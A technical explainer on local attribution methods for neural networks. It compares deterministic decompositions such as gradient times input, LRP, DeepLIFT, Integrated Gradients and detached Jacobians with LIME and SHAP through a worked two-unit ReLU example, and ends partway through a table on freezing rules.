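# Explaining one prediction from the model alone, or from samples and data: deterministic decomposition compared with LIME and SHAP

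## What is a local explanation, and what can it be computed from?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a credit model scored an applicant at 0.31 or why an image classifier labelled a photograph a greyhound. A global explanation, by contrast, describes how features influence predictions across an entire dataset (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026, *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*). Much of the demand for local explanations comes from people affected by a decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) mentions loans, graduate admissions and job interviews as cases where many have argued for a right to an explanation. It also requires, at a minimum, that an explanation tell its recipient something about the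 model that the prediction alone does not.

The most common form of local explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then compare the list with what she knows about flu.

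Some methods compute an attribution from the trained model and the input alone, by splitting the output according to a fixed rule. Others, including LIME and SHAP, the two best known, run the model on many altered copies of the input, and some also use training data. Making this contrast precise requires a few terms and one small network.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Here, a model is a function f that turns a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd) into a single number f(x). For a classifier with several classes, f is the score of the class being explained.

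A neural network computes f in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" if its sum is negative, in which case it contributes nothing to later layers. The computation from input to output is called the forward pass. Training fixes the weights and biases, and after that the same input always gives the same output.

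The running example has two inputs and two ReLU units:

f(x1, x2) = relu(2·x1 − x2) + 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 3)

The input to explain is x = (2, 2). The values before the ReLUs are 2·2 − 2 = 2 and 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Both are positive, so both units are on, and the output is 2 + 2·1 = 4. An attribution assigns x1 and x2 each a share of that 4. Since both features equal 2, any difference between their shares must come from the network or from a choice made by whoever is explaining the prediction.

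### Why a linear model explains itself

The model f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 5 has no ReLUs, so its arithmetic explains each prediction. At the input (2, 1), the output is 6 − 2 + 5 = 9, where x1 added 6, x2 subtracted 2, and the constant added 5. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states the general point: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Practitioners debug linear models by inspecting each coefficient times its feature value, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

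Even for a linear model, the contributions depend on the baseline. Weight times value measures each contribution from zero, which may be a poor baseline for features that are never zero, such as a loan applicant's age. Another option is to measure from the average input, multiplying each weight by the feature's distance from its average. If the average input is (1, 1), x1 contributes 3·(2 − 1) = 3 and x2 contributes −2·(1 − 1) = 0. Lundberg and Lee derive weight times distance from the average as the SHAP attribution of a linear model, assuming the features are independent.

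Attributions measure contributions relative to a chosen input, called the reference point or baseline. They are complete if they add up to the prediction minus the model's output at the reference point. Both answers above are complete relative to their own reference points. The model outputs 5 at zero, and the attributions from zero, 6 and −2, add up to 4, which is 9 − 5. It outputs 6 at the average, and the attributions from the average add up to 3, which is 9 − 6. Completeness does not determine which reference point to use or, in most models, how to divide the total.

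A linear model can also be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

### Why a deep network does not

In a deep network, no single weight gives a feature's effect on the output, and that effect can change from one input to another. In the running example, x2 enters the first unit with weight −1 and the second with weight +1, and the output layer doubles the second unit's value. At (1, 1) the second unit is off and the output is 1; raising x2 by 0.1 lowers the output to 0.9. At (2, 2) both units are on, and the same change raises the output from 4 to 4.1.

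A ReLU network computes one linear function plus a constant for all inputs that turn on the same units. Each such set of inputs is a linear region, and the coefficients change from one region to the next.

The natural substitute for a linear model's coefficient is the gradient, the list of slopes that measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes a tiny amount. Software computes it in a single backward pass through the network. But multiplying each slope by its feature's value, as with a coefficient, can miss a feature's contribution, because a slope describes the effect of a small further change and not necessarily how the output reached its current value. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a single ReLU. Let f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), with reference point 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 between these points, and only one feature could have raised it. But f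 is flat beyond x = 1, so its gradient at 2 is zero, and gradient times value gives the feature no credit.

Features that act jointly pose a separate difficulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x1·x2 at (1, 1). Measured from (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves f at zero, so giving each feature half the credit seems fair. Measured from (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so x2 gets all the credit. Both answers are correct, but they compare the prediction with different reference points. The paper concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. This seems right even for methods that use no data points, because using all zeros as the reference point is also an assumption.

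### Three distinctions that come apart

Researchers usually sort explanation methods into two groups. The *Saliency Maps* chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, separates gradient-based methods from methods like LIME and SHAP, which manipulate parts of the input. Oliva and Lago-Fernández separate model-specific methods from model-agnostic ones, which treat the model as a black box. Such labels are useful, but "model-only versus sampling" tends to conflate what a method uses, whether it is random, and which inputs its numbers describe.

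Gradient times input requires differentiating the network, which in practice means having access to the network itself. LIME only needs to submit inputs to the model and observe the outputs, to which it fits a small linear model. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, also needs only outputs from the model, but it commonly fills in "absent" features from background data, a set of examples usually drawn from the training set. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, uses the splits in decision trees and the number of training examples that passed through each node. Its result therefore depends on the training data, even though no dataset has to be supplied when the explanation is computed.

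Researchers disagree about whether a local explanation needs data. Günther and colleagues define an explanation algorithm as something that takes a function and a point, and add that other factors, such as the data distribution, might also influence the result. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define an attribution as valid only if it is based on an unmodified dataset from the distribution on which the model operates. LIME does not meet this requirement because it generates its own data points. Gradient times input would also fail, because it uses no dataset.

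A method can need access to a network's weights without its answer depending on how those weights are arranged. The first unit of the running example, relu(2·x1 − x2), could equally be written ½·relu(4·x1 − 2·x2), which has different weights but computes the same function. A method has implementation invariance if it always gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the layers by their own rules, lack it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, count SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that have it.

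An explanation method can be random or deterministic whether or not it reads the model's internals. LIME treats the model as a black box and draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same prediction can differ. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reads the network's gradients but is also random, because it averages them over copies of the input with random noise added. *DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) makes LIME deterministic while still treating the model as a black box. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, finds the cluster nearest to the input, and fits the linear model there. Ten runs on the same test case gave identical explanations, while LIME's varied, but the method depends on having the training data.

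SHAP's definition does not involve randomness. SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players, and computing it exactly means evaluating every subset of features. The running example has two features and so four subsets, which means KernelSHAP could evaluate them all and return the same answer every time, provided the background data is held fixed. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, which is why implementations sample. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) classifies 24 algorithms by how they remove features and, separately, by how they estimate the resulting values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees to compute exact values without sampling.

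A local explanation can be computed from the network's behaviour at the input x alone or over a range of inputs. Gradient times input uses only the computation at x. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference point to x. It is also deterministic and needs no training data, but almost every point it uses is an input other than x. In the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) crosses a boundary at (1.5, 1.5), where the second unit switches on. A method that uses only the computation at (2, 2) does not cover the unit's off state, whereas three quarters of the Integrated Gradients path lies there.

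LIME is meant to explain the model over a range of inputs around x, since Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation match the model's behaviour "in the vicinity of the instance". *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight explanation methods each fit a linear model to f over their own neighbourhood. Gradient times input is the limiting case in which the stretch of line covered by Integrated Gradients shrinks to the single point x. The paper also proves that when f is not linear, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other neighbourhood badly. An explanation of one computation can therefore disagree with an explanation of a neighbourhood even when each is accurate about what it describes.

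| Method | What it uses besides the input | Random? | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | The network's gradient | No | x alone |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients and a reference point | No | The straight line from the reference point to x |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | Yes | Noisy copies of x |
| LIME | Outputs only, in its original form for text and images | Yes | Copies of x with parts removed, nearer ones counting for more |
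| DLIME | Outputs and training data | No | Training examples in the cluster nearest to x |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs and background data | Yes, unless it tries every subset | Copies of x with subsets of features replaced |
| TreeSHAP | The trees, with training counts or background data | No | Every subset of features, present or absent |

In this report, a model-only explanation is an attribution computed deterministically from the trained network and the input, without random samples or training data. It may also use a fixed reference point. Examples are gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a reference point such as all zeros. A sampling-based explanation is an attribution estimated from the model's outputs or gradients on many altered copies of the input. Examples are LIME, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP as people normally run it. DLIME and TreeSHAP fit neither definition because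 they are deterministic but depend on training data.

LIME and gradient times input differ in what they are computed from, whether they use randomness, and the range of inputs they cover. If they disagree about a prediction, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which of these differences caused it. Gradient times input is easier to compare with Integrated Gradients from zero. Both are deterministic, use only the network's gradients, and measure from zero, so any disagreement between them comes from the range of inputs they cover.

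## How can a prediction be split among its inputs using only the network?

At the input (2, 2) both units of the running example are on, so dropping the two ReLUs from the formula changes nothing and leaves ordinary algebra:

f(x1, x2) = (2·x1 − x2) + 2·(x1 + x2 − 3) = 4·x1 + x2 − 6

At (2, 2) this gives 8 + 2 − 6 = 4, which is exactly the network's output. The same formula is exact for every input that turns both units on, that is, whenever 2·x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 3. The other linear regions have different formulas: 2·x1 − x2 where only the first unit is on, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 6 where only the second is on, and 0 where both are off.

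### Reading the coefficients off the units

To find the coefficients at a given input, we run the forward pass and remove the units that are off. For each feature, we then multiply the weights along each remaining route to the output and add up the products. The feature x1 reaches the output through the first unit (2·1 = 2) and the second (1·2 = 2), so its coefficient is 4. The routes for x2 give −1 and 2, so its coefficient is 1. The bias of −3 has one route, through an output weight of 2, so the constant is −6.

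Deeper networks have far too many routes to list, but matrix multiplication adds them all up at once. If W1, W2, ..., WL hold the weights of the layers, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, then

coefficients = WL · D(L−1) · W(L−1) · ... · D1 · W1

Each bias is multiplied by the same matrices from its own layer onwards, and the results add up to the constant. None of this needs special software. The function is linear around x, so its gradient there is the list of coefficients, and subtracting each coefficient times its feature from the output leaves the constant. The only exceptions are inputs exactly on a boundary, such as (1.5, 1.5), where the slope jumps and software has to pick a value by convention.

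Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) built an explanation method called OpenBox on this fact in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. They proved that a network of ReLUs, or of other units made of straight-line pieces, is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each valid inside one flat-sided region of the input space. The class scores are linear within each region, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N on-off patterns, but far fewer occur in practice. For networks with 10 hidden units, which allow at most 1,024 patterns, Chu and colleagues counted 78 on one task and 23 on another.

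OpenBox also reports the region's boundaries, which are linear too. In the running example, the region is where 2·x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 3 > 0. The network uses the coefficients (4, 1) at (2, 2) because that point satisfies both inequalities.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on small greyscale images of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags and another distinguished coats from pullovers, each after training on 8,000 images. LIME was too slow to explain all 6,000 test images per task within 24 hours, so they sampled 600 for each. To measure exactness, they compared the predictions of each method's local linear model with the network's. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image. LIME's were somewhat off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1, so they were not valid probabilities.

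The consistency test computed the cosine similarity between the explanations for each image and its nearest neighbour, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. OpenBox scored exactly 1 on about half the images, and LIME scored much lower. A third test set the pixels with the largest weights to zero. Zeroing the pixels OpenBox picked changed the predicted probability more, on average, and flipped more labels than zeroing the pixels LIME picked.

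The exactness result was almost inevitable, because OpenBox repeats the network's own arithmetic while LIME fits one linear model to many altered images. The consistency result depends heavily on how few regions these networks have. In versions that Chu and colleagues trained to have sparse, non-negative weights, a single region held more than 98% of the training images. The result may not hold for large networks, where in the worst case the number of places where the gradient jumps grows exponentially with depth, and nearby inputs can then have quite different coefficients. The pixel test is better evidence because either method could have won it, but it covered only the sparse networks.

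OpenBox is now mainly of historical interest. For a single input, its coefficients are the gradient of the class score, which any deep-learning library can compute in one backward pass. OpenBox does not specify how to turn these coefficients into contributions or how to handle the constant. Several methods published between 2015 and 2017 had already addressed these questions.

### From coefficients to contributions

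A coefficient measures sensitivity, and a feature with a large coefficient may still have contributed little. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar in the second investment adds more to the predicted capital. But if someone puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the total and the second only $10,000.

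Gradient times input does the same for a network, using slopes in place of fixed coefficients. In the running example the gradient is (4, 1), so the contributions are 4·2 = 8 and 1·2 = 2. They add up to 10, but the output is 4. The difference of −6 is the constant term, which belongs to neither feature.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gets to contributions without mentioning slopes. It starts with the output, calls that amount "relevance", and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where whatever flows into a junction must flow out again. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides each unit's relevance in proportion to what each input fed into that unit's sum:

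Rj = sum over k of (aj · wjk / zk) · Rk

Here aj is the value of unit j, wjk is the weight from j to a unit k in the next layer, zk is the sum entering unit k (including its bias, bk), and Rk is the relevance that k has already received. The bias is assigned a fraction bk/zk of Rk.

In the running example, the output of 4 is the sum of 2 from each of two units, so each unit receives a relevance of 2. The first unit's sum was 4 − 2 = 2, so its relevance splits into 4 for x1 and −2 for x2. The second unit's sum was 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Its relevance is twice that, so every term doubles.

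| | x1 | x2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the first unit | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Through the second unit | 4 | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | −6 | 4 |

The result is again (8, 2), with −6 for the bias, and this is no accident. Write each unit's relevance as its value times some factor, Rk = ak·ck. If unit k is on, its value equals its sum, so ak and zk cancel in the rule and unit j receives aj·wjk·ck. If unit k is off, its value is zero and it passes nothing back. Dividing by aj gives

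cj = sum of wjk · ck over the units k that are on

A backward pass computes slopes by this rule. Both calculations start from 1 at the output, so the factor that reaches an input feature is that feature's slope, and the feature's relevance is its slope times its value. On ReLU networks, LRP-0 and gradient times input are therefore the same method.

This equality holds for networks with biases too, as long as zk includes the bias. Sarpong and Commey state it only for networks without biases, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues has no such condition, and the running example has a bias.

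The equality does depend on the ReLU. A sigmoid unit, which squashes its sum into the range from 0 to 1, outputs 0.5 when its sum is zero, so the ratio of value to sum can become enormous. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave no meaningful attributions on networks with such units, even with the ε-rule, a variant meant to keep the division under control. That rule, LRP-ε, adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

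Rj = sum over k of aj · wjk / (zk + ε · sign(zk)) · Rk

Adding ε removes a little relevance at every unit, and proportionally more at units whose sums are small. With ε = 0.1 at the two hidden units, the relevances in the running example shrink from (8, 2) to about (7.4, 1.7). As ε goes to zero, the rule becomes LRP-0.

Another variant, LRP-γ, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ in both the numerator and the denominator before dividing up the relevance. This favours inputs that raise a unit's value over inputs that lower it. With γ = 1, the running example gives about 4.3 for x1, 0.9 for x2 and −1.2 for the bias, which still add up to 4. Samek and colleagues consider the rule particularly suitable for the lower layers of image networks and use other rules higher up. LRP computes its answer from the network and the input alone, but someone must first choose γ and the rule for each layer,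 because the trained network doesn't determine them.

### Measuring from a reference point

Gradient times input can change sharply near a threshold even when the output barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a single unit, relu(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the feature's contribution are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the feature's contribution is 10.1 and the bias's is −10.

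Their method, DeepLIFT, avoids the jump by explaining differences. It runs the network twice, once on the input and once on a reference point, and records how far each unit's value moved between the two runs. In place of a slope, each ReLU gets a multiplier, given by what Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale rule:

multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's sum)

Multipliers combine through the layers as slopes do, and a feature's contribution is its final multiplier times its difference from its reference value. For relu(x − 10) with reference 0, raising the input from 0 to 10.1 raises x − 10 by 10.1 and the output by 0.1, so the feature contributes 0.1. The bias contributes nothing because it is the same in both runs and cancels out.

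In the running example, with (0, 0) as the reference point, the first unit's sum and output both go from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The second unit's sum goes from −3 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/4. The multiplier for x1 is then 2·1 + 1·(1/4)·2 = 2.5, and for x2 it is −1·1 + 1·(1/4)·2 = −0.5. Both features change by 2, so the contributions are 5 for x1 and −1 for x2. They add up to 4, the full difference between f(2, 2) = 4 and f(0, 0) = 0.

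Integrated Gradients starts from the same two points but looks at the inputs between them. Sundararajan and colleagues define the contribution of feature i, for an input x and a reference point x′, as

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ (slope of f with respect to xi, at x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Each feature's contribution is its distance from its reference value times the average slope along the way. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the contributions sum to the integral of f's rate of change along the line, which equals the total change in f.

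In the running example, the gradient is (2, −1) for the first three quarters of the line, then (4, 1) once the second unit switches on. The average slope is 0.75·2 + 0.25·4 = 2.5 for x1 and 0.75·(−1) + 0.25·1 = −0.5 for x2. Multiplying each by 2 gives (5, −1), the same result as DeepLIFT.

Software usually approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at a finite number of points. With five evenly spaced points (t = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), the result would be (4.8, −1.2), which adds up to 3.6 instead of 4. The shortfall is a sign that five points are too few.

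DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree here because the network has a single hidden layer. Each unit's sum therefore changes at a constant rate along the line, so the Rescale multiplier is exactly the ReLU's average slope. With more layers, the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages. Suppose the running example's output passes through one more unit, relu(f − 1), making the final output at (2, 2) equal to 3. DeepLIFT gives the new unit a multiplier of 3/4 and scales (5, −1) down to (3.75, −0.75). Integrated Gradients gives (3, 0) because the new unit is off for the first half of the line. Both pairs add up to 3. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests, especially on simple models, but not in recurrent networks whose units multiply each other's values. In those networks, DeepLIFT can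 even lose completeness, which matters for transformers because their attention layers also multiply values.

Gradient times input assigns x2 a contribution of 2, while Integrated Gradients from zero assigns it −1. Both results are correct. At (2, 2), a small increase in x2 raises the output, but over most of the line from (0, 0), increasing x2 lowers it because the second unit is still off. The choice of reference point also matters. From (1, 1), where the output is 1, both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give (3, 0), so x2 no longer contributes negatively.

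### What to do with the bias

The (8, 2) from gradient times input is misleading on its own, because it sums to 10 while the output is 4. One remedy is to report the constant, −6, as a third number, like the intercept of a linear model. FullGrad, which Sarpong and Commey describe, does this systematically by adding the contributions of the biases in every layer to those of the features, so that the total equals the output.

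This accounting is accurate, but a network's constant can change with the input, unlike the intercept of a linear model. In the running example, the constant is −6 at (2, 2) and 0 at (1, 1), because the bias of −3 only counts once x1 and x2 have switched the second unit on. Labelling the −6 "bias" therefore hides its dependence on the features.

Another remedy is to divide the bias among the features, as DeepLIFT does at the second unit when its reference point is zero. LRP-0 splits that unit's contribution of 2 into 4 for each feature and −6 for the bias. DeepLIFT splits it between the features alone, in proportion to what each fed in, so each gets 1. Each feature therefore absorbs −3 of the bias, which accounts for the entire difference between (8, 2) and (5, −1). Other splits also sum to 4. For example, scaling (8, 2) down to that total gives (3.2, 0.8), in which x2 raises the prediction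 instead of lowering it. The case for DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients therefore depends on whether somebody wants to compare the input with the reference point.

Another option is to build networks without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that in such networks Integrated Gradients from zero equals gradient times input. Without biases, scaling the input scales every sum in the network by the same factor, so f(t·x) = t·f(x) for any t ≥ 0. Shrinking the input towards zero therefore never changes the sign of a sum, and no unit switches on or off along the way. The line from zero to x lies in a single linear region, where the gradient is constant, so the average gradient that Integrated Gradients uses equals the gradient at x. The result requires only that the network's activation and pooling functions scale in the same way,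 as ReLU does.

Without the −3, the function in the running example becomes relu(2·x1 − x2) + 2·relu(x1 + x2). Its gradient is (4, 1) all the way from zero to (2, 2), so both methods give (8, 2), which adds up to the new output of 10.

The proof also covers functions whose output grows as a power of the factor that scales the inputs. For f = x1·x2, doubling both inputs quadruples the output, and Integrated Gradients from zero equals gradient times input divided by 2. At (1, 1), this gives each input 1/2, the even split that seemed fair earlier.

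A bias-free network is faster to explain because one gradient replaces the 20 to 300 that Integrated Gradients usually takes. However, it is a different model from the network with biases. Deleting the −3 changed the output from 4 to 10, so explaining a finished network with its biases removed does not explain the original. The network has to be trained without them. Hesse and colleagues did this in two application areas and report that accuracy fell surprisingly little.

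Samek and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same equality. If integrating from zero only reproduces a single gradient, it also reproduces any noise in that gradient, which they consider a reason not to integrate along that line. In their experiments, they average over several starting points near zero.

Different methods can also agree on an answer that isn't sensible. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss the function min(x1, x2), which a ReLU network can compute without biases as x1 − relu(x1 − x2). At (3, 2) the output is 2. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from zero and the Rescale rule all assign the whole 2 to x2 and nothing to x1, although the output would be zero if either feature were zero. They added a second rule to DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately and gives each feature 1.

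### DLBacktrace, a method without a baseline?

Choosing a reference point takes judgement, so a method that needed none would be attractive. In *DLBacktrace*, Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues (2024) describe a method that they say is deterministic and needs no baselines, auxiliary models or sampled data. Like LRP, it passes relevance back from the output to the input. All five authors work at AryaXAI, a vendor of explainability software that distributes DLBacktrace as an open-source library.

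In the default mode, each unit has a relevance r and a sum T, which includes the bias. An input that raised T by p receives (p/T)·r. The bias also receives its proportional share, and inputs to units whose activation function has saturated may receive nothing. A second, "contrastive" mode keeps two scores for each unit, one for support and one for opposition.

The default mode matches LRP-0 except for inputs that lowered the sum. LRP-0 gives these inputs negative relevance, but the published formula has an extra minus sign that makes it positive. In the running example, where the starting relevance is the output of 4, the formula gives x2 a relevance of +2 at the first unit, even though x2 lowered the sum there. The totals are 8 for x1, 6 for x2 and −6 for the bias, which add up to 8 instead of 4. The sign may be a misprint. Without it, the default mode gives 8 to x1 and 2 to x2, and is the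 same as gradient times input on any ReLU network.

The method is deterministic, as claimed, because nothing in its rules is random. But it needs no baseline from the user only because it already uses zero as one. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input implicitly measures from zero, and the same applies here, because an input of zero adds nothing to any sum and so never receives relevance. A temperature entered as 0 degrees Celsius would get no relevance, while the same temperature entered as 273 kelvin could get a lot, even if the two networks always gave the same output.

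The benchmarks give mixed results and leave out LRP, the obvious comparison. On 500 small photographs, DLBacktrace's attributions correlated only weakly (0.199) with the effect of altering the corresponding pixels, but clearly better than those of four gradient-based methods (at most 0.018). On 1,024 loan records, DLBacktrace beat LIME and SHAP on a robustness measure (0.562, against 0.933 and 0.684, where lower is better), but SHAP gave simpler explanations.

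Sankarapu and colleagues removed words from film reviews and compared the damage from removing the most important words first with the damage from removing the least important first. A larger gap means a better ranking. Integrated Gradients scored 53.5, SmoothGrad 23.7 and DLBacktrace 15.3. The researchers nevertheless conclude that DLBacktrace is more robust and accurate across various types of model, which their results on text contradict.

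## Can the predictions of a transformer be split in the same way?

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, lack the linear regions that made the running example easy to split. Their output curves almost everywhere, so the gradient-times-input terms generally don't add up to the output, even with a constant for the biases. Most researchers who split transformer predictions therefore hold some parts of the network constant first. The terms can then add up exactly to the output, but the researchers have to choose which parts to hold constant.

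### Where the arithmetic stops being linear

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding. Its layers update these lists in turn, and the final layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. An attribution measures how much each token in the text contributed to the logit of the predicted token.

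Attention layers move information between tokens. From each token's current list, the model computes a query, a key and a value, all by matrix multiplication. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to get scores, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and adds up the values using those weights:

output = sum over tokens i of Ai · Vi, where A = softmax(Q · K / √d)

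Here d is the length of the queries and keys. Attention would be a linear function of the values if the weights A were fixed, but the weights also depend on the tokens, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another.

The simplest function of this kind is x1·x2. At (3, 4) the output is 12 and the gradient is (4, 3), so gradient times input gives each feature 12. The total is 24, twice the output.

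Normalisation layers cause the opposite error. They divide each list by its typical size to keep the numbers in a workable range. RMSNorm, a common version, divides by the root mean square, which for the list (3, 4) is about 3.54, so the result is (0.85, 1.13). The list (6, 8) gives the same result, because doubling every number also doubles the divisor. For the output 0.85, gradient times input assigns 0.54 to the 3 and −0.54 to the 4, which add up to zero rather than to 0.85.

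Both errors follow from the scaling argument used for bias-free networks. If multiplying all inputs by c multiplies the output by c^k, the gradient-times-input scores sum to k times the output. For a product of two inputs, k is 2, and for normalisation, it is 0.

Many language models also replace ReLU with a smooth activation function such as Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid acts as a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1. At z = 2, the output is 1.76, but the slope is 1.09, so slope times input gives 2.18.

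### Freezing the parts that depend on the input

Attention, normalisation and Swish all multiply something by a factor that depends on the input. To split their outputs, we record each factor during the forward pass and then treat it as a constant. At z = 2 the Swish gate is 0.88, and 0.88·2 gives the correct output, 1.76. In the normalisation example, the frozen divisor gives 3/3.54 = 0.85, all of which is credited to the 3. If an attention layer gives two tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5, so the first token gets 3 and the second gets 2.

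ReLU fits the same pattern, with a gate that is exactly 0 or 1. A small change in the input does not normally change the gate, so freezing it does not affect the gradient. Freezing a Swish gate or an attention weight does affect the gradient, because these values change with every small change in the input.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and a normalisation layer called LayerNorm as the main reasons for unreliable explanations, and introduced freezing to LRP. This version of LRP, now known as CP-LRP, treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is equivalent to gradient times input on a suitably frozen network. To freeze these factors, a programmer "detaches" them, so that the software treats them as constants when it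 computes gradients. This doesn't change the model's output.

### Golden's detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied freezing to entire language models. A Jacobian is the table of slopes for a function with many outputs, and the "detached Jacobian" is the table that results after freezing the attention weights, normalisation divisors and activation gates. It contains one matrix Ji for each input token i, and together the matrices reproduce the model's final list of numbers, from which it computes its logits:

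output = J1 · (embedding of token 1) + ... + Jk · (embedding of token k)

Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models tested, has 3,072 numbers in each embedding, so each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. The split has no constant term because the method relies on linear layers without biases, which many open models use.

The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covered six model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with models up to a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The reconstruction error was about one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and one part in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. In the final version, whose largest model is Qwen 3 14B, the error is below 10^-13 with 64-bit numbers. The error shrinks as precision grows, which suggests that rounding is its only source. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, gave a reconstruction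 far from the actual output.

This exactness is expected, because freezing replaces each factor with its own value, so the total must be right if the code is correct. The simplicity of the matrices is more interesting. Golden measured their stable rank, which is 1 if a matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same output. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. The main directions were often readable too. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama continued with "most", the leading output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first". The leading input directions corresponded to "bridge" and "Marin", and to some words with no clear connection to the text.

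Golden takes the low rank to mean that the models work in very low-dimensional subspaces. That may be right, but the rank of the detached Jacobian measures only how many directions the frozen map uses. The detached Jacobian is not the model's true table of slopes, so the output could still move in other directions if an embedding changed.

In a pilot experiment, Golden took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B and mixed its output into the model's processing of other prompts. The model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden considers this evidence that the matrices capture real meaning, but it is weak evidence because a matrix of rank near 1 steers the model towards much the same output whatever it multiplies, and the paper shows only three examples.

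The map holds only at the input for which Golden computed it. Golden writes that the detached Jacobian "will be extremely different" a short distance away, because the model's function is so strongly curved. The final title drops the word "locally" for this reason. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, since real text uses only the embeddings of actual tokens. But the frozen map cannot be used to find out what would have happened with a different word, which people often want to know.

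### Freezing is a choice

An exact total does not show that the right parts were frozen. For x1·x2 at (3, 4), several rules are available:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze x1 at 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Freeze x2 at 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Split evenly | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient times input | 12 | 12 | 24 |

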